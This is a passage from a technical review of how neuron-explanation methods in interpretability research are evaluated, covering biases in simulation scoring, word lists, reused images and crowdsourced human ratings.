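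To see how much this matters, suppose that only one in 20 occurrences of "stop" in ordinary text follows "don't" or "won't", and that the two are equally common. The approximation √(precision × recall) then gives these correlations:

| Explanation | Top-and-random excerpts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" (too broad) | about 1 | 0.22 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" (correct) | 1 | 1 |
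| "stop" after "don't" (too narrow) | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The broad explanation scores higher than the narrow one on top-and-random excerpts but much lower on ordinary text. The same bias of top-and-random excerpts towards broad explanations makes top-and-random correlation fail the Extra Labels test.

Choi and colleagues used the 20 strongest excerpts and five random ones for each neuron, and say they included the random ones to penalise broad descriptions. The random excerpts do penalise a description such as "technical terms", which would fit words in many of them. But they do little to penalise "the word 'stop'", because five random excerpts are unlikely to contain a counterexample.

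The sampling favours explainers that are given only the strongest excerpts. They have no examples where the neuron doesn't respond to "stop", so they have little reason to mention "don't". Another explainer might look for such examples and write the correct explanation, but top-and-random scoring would score that explanation almost no higher. The problem was noticed early. The contribution statement of Bills and colleagues credits Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and being the first to notice that explanations were too broad.

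#### High scores and wrong explanations

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons more strictly. It treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron responds to all texts that refer to a concept and no others. It also tested whether the neuron affected the network's behaviour as the explanation implied. Even the explanations GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

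*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reports a precision of 0.64 for the 0.6% of neurons with the highest scores from GPT-4. More than a third of the texts that fitted an explanation therefore did not activate its neuron, as one would expect if the explanations were too broad. Even with perfect recall, the F1-score would be only 0.78.

This test still uses language models, and Oikarinen and colleagues classify its concept source as a combination of generated text and a model's labels. But it starts from texts that fit the explanation and checks whether the neuron responds, whereas top-and-random sampling starts mostly from texts that already activate the neuron. The test is therefore much better at finding false positives.

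#### Credit for finding the right excerpt

Top-and-random scores can also be high when an explanation doesn't identify the tokens that matter. Chen splits the score into a part from within excerpts and a part from between them:

r = r_w · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − η̂²) + r_b · η · η̂

Here r_w is the correlation between predicted and actual responses after subtracting each excerpt's mean from both, and r_b is the correlation between the excerpts' mean predicted and mean actual responses. η² is the share of variation in actual responses that lies between excerpts, and η̂² is the same share for predicted responses.

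Suppose a neuron responds to the word "anchor" in passages about sailing. Given the explanation "text about sailing", the simulator may predict a moderate response to every token in these passages. These predictions do not correlate with the neuron's responses within a passage, but they still separate the sailing passages from the random ones, so the explanation gets credit for the second part of the score.

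A simulator that predicted each excerpt's true mean response for every token in that excerpt would score exactly η. For the 400 neurons that Chen sampled, η averages 0.288, well above GPT-4's actual score of 0.160. An explainer that identifies the topic of the strongest excerpts could therefore compete with one that identifies the words that cause the response. Most of Jev's 0.037 lead over GPT-4 also comes from differences between excerpts (0.027) rather than within them (0.010).

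### Scores that don't depend on the explanation

Chen also found that simple rules that ignore the explanation could beat language models on several tests. For fuzzing, he studied 1,001 stored runs on 500 GPT-2 features from Neuronpedia, a public database. The activating excerpts were usually centred on the token with the strongest response, so their middle token was nearly always marked, while the middle token of the other excerpts almost never was. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models averaged 0.838.

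The database doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them using the code he believes was used. If the marks on the non-activating excerpts are placed at random instead, the rule's expected accuracy is 0.880, which is no longer clearly better than the language models'. But a rule that only counts the marks reached 0.969, and its result doesn't depend on where those marks were.

Such a clue doesn't favour one explainer if all of them are scored on the same test, because it is equally available with every explanation. It may hide differences between explainers by giving every explanation a high score. It can also mislead anyone who compares explainers from different papers, since the clues vary between pipelines.

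There is little evidence that the clues change rankings. Chen used Jev to score 105 explanations of 49 features, first on Neuronpedia's excerpts and then on ordinary text without the position clue. The same explanation scored highest in both tests for 36 features, compared with about 24 expected by chance. But the top explanation differed between two halves of the same test about as often as it did between the two tests, so the samples were too small to show whether the clue had changed the order.

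### When the explainer sees the same kind of evidence as the test

An explainer has an advantage if it works from the same kind of evidence that the evaluator uses. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, shows its explainer the excerpts with the strongest responses and others sampled in proportion to response strength. GPT-4o mini then judges 14 test excerpts: two with the strongest responses, two sampled by strength and ten random ones. The four excerpts meant to activate the feature are thus selected in the same two ways as the explainer's examples. An explanation that also covered weaker responses would gain little, because the test rarely includes them.

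Chen found that Delphi uses the same random seed to select examples for the explainer and for the test, so the explainer had already seen ten of each feature's 50 test examples. If this raised accuracy on those ten by 0.2, overall accuracy would rise by 0.04. Every explainer run inside Delphi has the same possible advantage, but explanations produced outside it, including human ones, may not.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) examined a broader form of this problem. A feature of a language model can be described by the inputs that activate it or by its effect on the model's output. The paper compared the usual explainer, which reads the inputs that activate a feature most strongly, with two that use evidence about outputs. It evaluated the descriptions by how well they matched the activating inputs and how well they captured the effect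 on the output.

Output-based descriptions captured a feature's effects better than input-based descriptions did, and were often more abstract versions of them. Combining all three explainers gave the best results on both evaluations.

An evaluation that uses only inputs would therefore favour the usual explainer over the other two, even when those two correctly describe what a feature does. Whether this counts as bias depends on the purpose. The input-based test suits someone who wants to know when a feature is active, and in that case the explainer that scores best deserves to be preferred. It is the wrong test for choosing an explainer to help change the model's behaviour by strengthening a feature.

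The combined explainer's success is easier to interpret because it has the relevant kind of evidence for either evaluation. It may also do well because its descriptions contain more content. LINE's correlation with SigLIP similarly rose when Zaigrajew and colleagues joined three concepts into one label. Comparing descriptions of equal length would show how much of the combined explainer's lead comes from the variety of its evidence.

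## When vocabularies, test images and human labels favour a method

An explainer can have an advantage even if it shares no metric or model with the evaluator. Its word list may contain the right answer when its rivals' lists don't, or the evaluator may test it on the same images it used to choose its labels. Using human judges doesn't remove the problem, because their judgments depend on what researchers show them.

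### Class names in the word list

Zaigrajew and colleagues noticed that CoSy's 2024 comparison added the class names of ImageNet and Places365 to the usual word lists of INVERT and CLIP-Dissect. They say this raised both explainers' scores. They removed the extra names for their own comparison, leaving INVERT with ImageNet's 1,000 class names and CLIP-Dissect with the 20,000 most common English words. The table gives the 2024 and 2026 scores for the four networks that appear in both papers.

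| Network (training data) | INVERT, AUC | CLIP-Dissect, AUC | INVERT, MAD | CLIP-Dissect, MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (ImageNet) | 0.93 → 0.85 | 0.93 → 0.90 | 3.23 → 2.16 | 3.85 → 3.42 |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 0.96 → 0.88 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 4.62 → 2.81 | 4.98 → 3.56 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.89 → 0.79 | 0.78 → 0.74 | 1.67 → 1.05 | 1.29 → 1.00 |
| ResNet50 (Places365) | 0.94 → 0.84 | 0.92 → 0.89 | 3.54 → 2.04 | 3.73 → 3.69 |

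Every score fell, and INVERT lost more AUC on average (0.09) than CLIP-Dissect (0.045). INVERT tied or led on AUC in all four networks in 2024, but CLIP-Dissect led in two of them in 2026. If the scores are independent, the difference between the two explainers' average drops is about 2.7 standard errors.

The missing class names probably don't explain all of this. INVERT's usual list already contains the ImageNet class names, so it should have lost little on the networks trained on ImageNet, but its AUC fell by 0.08 to 0.10 there, about as much as on Places365. Sampling is unlikely to explain INVERT's fall on the ImageNet ResNet50, which is more than four standard errors, although the two papers sampled their neurons separately, 50 per network in 2024 and 100 in 2026. Another possible cause is a change in the pictures, because INVERT needs labelled pictures for every name it considers, and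 a different list may have meant different pictures.

CLIP-Dissect's scores fit the vocabulary explanation better. Its MAD fell by 1.42 on the ImageNet ResNet50 but by only 0.04 on the Places365 ResNet50. Many ImageNet classes are animal species or dog breeds, which rarely appear among common English words, while scenes often have everyday names such as "kitchen". Isolating the effect would require running each explainer with both lists on the same neurons and pictures.

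Explainers with the same vocabulary can also get very different scores. In the 2026 comparison, LINE's Vocab Only version and INVERT both chose from the ImageNet class names, but Vocab Only had an AUC of 0.90 over all six networks and INVERT had 0.82. The full version of LINE, which can propose new words, reached 0.95. More than half of LINE's lead over INVERT therefore comes from how it chooses among the same names, and the rest comes from the rounds of proposing new words.

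Part of Vocab Only's lead may be method bias, because it tests its candidates on pictures from the same image generator that CoSy uses. But Vocab Only also leads on the SigLIP correlation (0.045 to 0.024), which involves no generated pictures. This difference is more than eight standard errors, so Vocab Only's labels seem to be better.

### When a word list suits the network

A vocabulary can help an explainer on one network and hurt it on another. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested versions of ResNet18 and ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and on Places365. The next table shows the 2026 scores averaged over ResNet18 and ResNet50.

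| Explainer | AUC, ImageNet | AUC, Places365 | Correlation, ImageNet | Correlation, Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.970 | 0.935 | 0.069 | 0.044 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.885 | 0.890 | 0.037 | 0.027 |
| INVERT | 0.865 | 0.820 | 0.048 | 0.018 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.810 | 0.845 | 0.055 | 0.061 |

For scene-recognition networks, INVERT was limited to a list of mostly objects and animals. Its correlation fell by more than half, and its AUC went from above Describe-and-Dissect's to below it. Describe-and-Dissect, which generates free text, was the only explainer whose correlation didn't fall. The test photographs also changed from ImageNet to Places365, which could raise or lower all the scores but wouldn't obviously reverse the order of two explainers on its own.

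LINE can propose scenes, but its search starts from ImageNet class names, and its correlation also fell. The starting list can prevent it from finding a concept. Zaigrajew and colleagues report that LINE never reached the right description for one feature related to graduation clothing because the starting names were unrelated to it. They also think the feature was hard to describe.

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that explainers using the Broden dataset, such as Network Dissection, scored poorly on networks trained on ImageNet. The paper says this is probably because Broden lacks concepts such as animal species, and suggests that these explainers might do better on early layers or on networks trained on Places365. The original CLIP-Dissect results support the suggestion about Places365, where Network Dissection's labels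 for output neurons were much closer to the correct names than on ImageNet. A benchmark of only ImageNet networks will therefore tend to understate how well Network Dissection works elsewhere.

### Exact matches on output neurons

Vocabulary matters most when the evaluator compares explanations with class names. If an output neuron represents the class "golden retriever", an explainer whose vocabulary includes that name can match it exactly, while one limited to common words may return "dog" and score zero.

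Three of CLIP-Dissect's scores under the mpnet encoder differ only in the word list, so they show how large this effect can be. Replacing Broden's words with 20,000 common words raised the similarity to the correct class names by 0.11, and replacing the common words with the ImageNet class names added another 0.45. The second gain is almost twice the gap between the best and worst results that any explainer got without the class names. If only one explainer in a comparison had the class names, their effect could easily outweigh a real difference in quality.

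Oikarinen and Weng's count of exact matches on a Places365 network avoided this problem because both explainers used the same word list, which included every correct name. If the count had covered all 365 output neurons, neither explainer could have scored above 73%, and a third explainer with the full list of scenes would have had an unearned advantage.

Even a fair exact-match test measures only how well an explainer finds the right answer on a list that contains it. It can't show whether a free-text explainer does better on hidden neurons that detect something that isn't on any list, such as a particular texture on a particular background.

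### Writing and scoring explanations on the same pictures

The NeuronEval paper recommends using one set of images to write explanations and another to score them, so that chance matches in the first set don't raise the score.

Suppose a neuron responds at random, so that every label is equally worthless. With 50 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures in each class, the AUC of each class name would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The best of 1,000 class names would reach about 0.63 on those pictures but only 0.5 on new ones. An explainer choosing from 20 names would reach about 0.58 on the original pictures.

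Overlap scores favour explainers with long word lists. The effect is much smaller for a neuron that clearly detects something, because the right label then scores far higher than the others, whether or not chance raises its score.

Testing an explanation on separate pictures rules out only chance matches. Training and validation pictures usually come from the same collection, so the same things tend to appear together in both. If most photographs of a certain fish show an angler holding it, a neuron that detects hands will look like a detector for that fish in both sets. Any explainer that relies on such photographs could make this mistake. A test on more photographs from the same source wouldn't reveal it, but a test on pictures from a different collection might.

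### How labels change with the pictures

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied how much an explainer's choice of label depends on its sample of pictures. They treat the search for a human label that matches part of a network as the reverse of training, which searches for a network that matches human labels. This let them adapt standard results about how well a choice made on a sample holds up on new data.

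For AUC, the result is as follows. Let n be the number of pictures, N the number of candidate labels and ρ the share of pictures that show a concept, which for simplicity is the same for every label. With probability at least 1 − δ, the AUC that an explainer measures for each label is within

r = √( ln(2N/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) )

of the label's true AUC. The label with the highest measured AUC is then at most 2r worse than the best label on the list.

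With 50,000 pictures, INVERT's 1,473 candidates and δ = 0.05, r is 0.035 for a concept that appears in a tenth of the pictures. For a concept as rare as a single ImageNet class, r is 0.33, which guarantees almost nothing. This is a worst-case bound, and typical errors are much smaller. But in simulations, Yan and colleagues found that AUC and recall were much less precise for rare concepts than precision and IoU. The length of the word list matters less, because N appears only inside a logarithm. Going from Broden's 1,197 words to 20,000 raises r by about 12%.

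Yan and colleagues then tested real explainers with a bootstrap, which imitates drawing new samples from the same population:

1. Draw a new set of pictures from the original set, with the same number of pictures but allowing repeats.
2. Run the explainer on the new set and record its label for the neuron.
3. Repeat this 100 times, then collect the most frequent labels until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

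The less stable an explainer is from run to run, the more labels it ends up with. On neurons of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Network Dissection was more stable than CLIP-Dissect, and its labels were more concrete. CLIP-Dissect's labels were more varied and included abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". It also found some concepts that Network Dissection missed, such as "birding" for one neuron.

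Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection may be more stable because it uses where in the image the neuron responds. The word lists could also explain part of the difference. A long list of English words contains many near-synonyms, so CLIP-Dissect could switch between "bird", "birds" and "birding" without changing its explanation. Near-synonyms also weaken the guarantee that the collected labels include the right one, because the proof assumes that the right label beats every other by a fixed margin. Grouping words by meaning before counting them would give a fairer comparison.

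An explainer can be stable without being accurate, since one that always answered "object" would be perfectly stable. But an unstable explainer probably gains more when the evaluator reuses the explainer's pictures to score it, because its choice of label depends more on which pictures were sampled. Scoring the labels from several resamples on pictures that none of them used would show how much of an explainer's score depends on chance in the sampling.

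### Human descriptions as the answer key

Human judgment can favour an explainer in the same ways as a labelling model can, though researchers often treat it as the neutral standard. The clearest example is MILAN, which was trained on crowdworkers' descriptions of neurons. Its original evaluation compared its output with other human descriptions using BERTScore, which uses a language model to estimate how similar two texts are.

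This evaluation could favour MILAN's style. If crowdworkers usually write short phrases such as "dog faces", MILAN will learn to do the same. Another explainer's answer, such as "Staffordshire bullterrier", may be just as accurate but will resemble the reference less.

MILAN and the crowdworkers also both work only from the image regions where a neuron responds most strongly. If the neuron responds more weakly to something else, both will leave it out, and another explainer's more complete explanation will match the reference less well.

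MILAN ranks much lower in evaluations that don't use these descriptions. It scored near chance on CoSy, and it had the lowest average correlation of eight explainers in Oikarinen and colleagues' test with SigLIP. Those evaluations have their own biases against general descriptions, so these results don't prove that the human references were misleading. But MILAN's agreement with human descriptions doesn't guarantee that its labels predict what a neuron responds to.

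### Raters who see only the strongest responses

Another common approach is to show crowdworkers the pictures that activate a neuron most strongly and ask how well an explanation fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues report that the papers on Network Dissection, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect all did this. They argue that this measures only recall, so it doesn't penalise labels that are too broad.

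Such a test can also fail to penalise labels that are too narrow. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to golden retrievers and moderately to all other dogs. The ten strongest pictures may all show golden retrievers, so "golden retriever", "dog" and "animal" fit every picture. The correct label is "dog", but a rater has no evidence for preferring it and may well choose "golden retriever" because it is the most specific.

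The test is therefore unlikely to reveal the mistakes of an explainer that uses only the pictures that activate the neuron most strongly. More raters wouldn't help, because they would all see the same ten pictures.

### A crowdsourced study of the full range of responses

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) designed a human evaluation that avoids this problem. Their paper, *Beyond Top Activations*, expands their 2025 study. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw an explanation and 15 pictures, and selected the pictures that contained the concept. They didn't need to judge the neuron. Their answers supplied the concept vector, and the score was the Pearson correlation between that vector and the neuron's responses.

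The study covered 100 neurons from each of two networks trained on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16. It compared five explainers, including CLIP-Dissect, INVERT limited to single labels, and Describe-and-Dissect. The other two were:

- **MAIA**, in which a multimodal language model investigates a neuron with tools, for example by generating or editing pictures.
- **Linear Explanations**, which describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". In this study it could use only one concept.

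#### Choosing which pictures to label

Labelling all 50,000 validation pictures for one explanation would have cost about $600. A random sample of 180 pictures would have been cheap but nearly useless, since it would contain an average of only 0.18 pictures from any one ImageNet class. *Beyond Top Activations* therefore used SigLIP to estimate which pictures showed each concept. It then sampled more often the pictures likely to have a large effect on the correlation, such as those that activate the neuron strongly and probably show the concept.

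Guided sampling would distort the score without a correction, so the study weighted each picture by p/q, where p is its probability of selection in a random sample and q is its probability under guided sampling. A picture that was ten times as likely to appear under guided sampling as in a random sample counted a tenth as much. One fifth of the sampling probability was spread evenly over all pictures, so every picture had some chance of selection and no weight could exceed 5.

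With this correction, SigLIP's mistakes in sampling should make a score less precise without biasing it. In a simulation, guided sampling cut the average relative error from 68% to 9% for concepts that SigLIP recognised almost perfectly. For concepts that it could barely recognise, the error stayed at 27%.

#### Correcting the raters' mistakes

The raters gave wrong answers about 23% of the time in a trial with known ImageNet labels. If a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 pictures, a rater with this error rate would correctly mark about 38 pictures as containing it and wrongly mark about 11,500 others.

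*Beyond Top Activations* collected three ratings per picture and used Bayes' rule to combine them with a prior estimate of the probability that the concept was present. One version of the analysis set this prior to 0.05 for every picture, so any differences between the pictures' final estimates came only from the ratings. The other used SigLIP's estimate for each picture, and the study's main results come from this version.

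In the second version, SigLIP's probability can outweigh the raters' answers. If SigLIP gives a concept a probability of 0.9 and two of the three raters say the concept is absent, the combined estimate is still 0.73. If SigLIP gives it a probability of 0.001 and all three raters say it is present, the combined estimate is only 0.04.

Evaluating one explanation cost $2.16, with three ratings for each of 180 pictures. The whole study covered 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs and cost $2,160.

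#### The ranking and SigLIP's part in it

The table gives the average correlations for both versions of the analysis. Standard errors are mostly between 0.01 and 0.02.

| Explainer | ResNet-50, raters only | ResNet-50, raters and SigLIP | ViT-B/16, raters only | ViT-B/16, raters and SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
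| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. According to *Beyond Top Activations*, this is because it was the only tested explainer designed to fit the full range of responses. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect did no better than the simpler explainers. The paper attributes this to the two methods' focus on the strongest responses and to their uneven quality.

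However, the tested version of Linear Explanations also uses SigLIP to decide which pictures contain a concept. Its SigLIP model was larger than the one that supplied the prior, but the two belong to the same family and may share errors. On the ViT-B/16, Linear Explanations led CLIP-Dissect by 0.088 with SigLIP's prior and by only 0.008 without it, a difference that isn't statistically significant (p = 0.43). In the smaller 2025 study, the lead also shrank without the prior, from 0.052 to 0.028.

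A bias towards Linear Explanations would produce this pattern, but so could the correction of raters' errors. SigLIP's prior removes some of these errors, which should raise the scores of accurate explanations. MAIA's score on the ViT-B/16 more than doubled as well, so a large increase doesn't by itself indicate bias. Repeating the analysis with SigLIP 2 as the prior gave similar results, but SigLIP 2 is too closely related to SigLIP to settle the question.

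The ranking of the other explainers is less certain than the paper's phrase "quite consistent" implies. On the ViT-B/16, Describe-and-Dissect came third and MAIA last based on the raters' answers alone, but the two swapped places when SigLIP's prior was added. On the ResNet-50, adding the prior moved INVERT from fourth to second. Raters without specialist knowledge may not recognise some of INVERT's class names, and SigLIP could be correcting their mistakes.

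Two other choices in the study may have helped Linear Explanations. The study scored the labels on the same validation pictures that the explainers had used to write them. With 50,000 pictures, the best of 20,000 unrelated words would reach a correlation of only about 0.02 by chance, and the raters' fresh judgments should reduce that further. But 0.02 is not small compared with some of the leads in the table.

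The researchers also used a SigLIP-based evaluation to select the explainers for the human study. In that evaluation, a version of Linear Explanations that uses dataset labels instead of SigLIP outscored MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect on both networks, but the human study included only the SigLIP version. Including both would have helped show whether the lead depended on SigLIP.

Another test supports Linear Explanations without using SigLIP's judgments as ground truth. For each class in three other image collections, the researchers found the ResNet-50 neuron whose explanation was closest to the class name, then measured how well that neuron detected the class. The neurons chosen through Linear Explanations had the highest average AUC in all three collections, although the lead over the next explainer ranged from 0.001 to 0.024. The method's first place is therefore reasonably well supported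 for these networks, but SigLIP's judgments may account for much of its large lead on the ViT-B/16.
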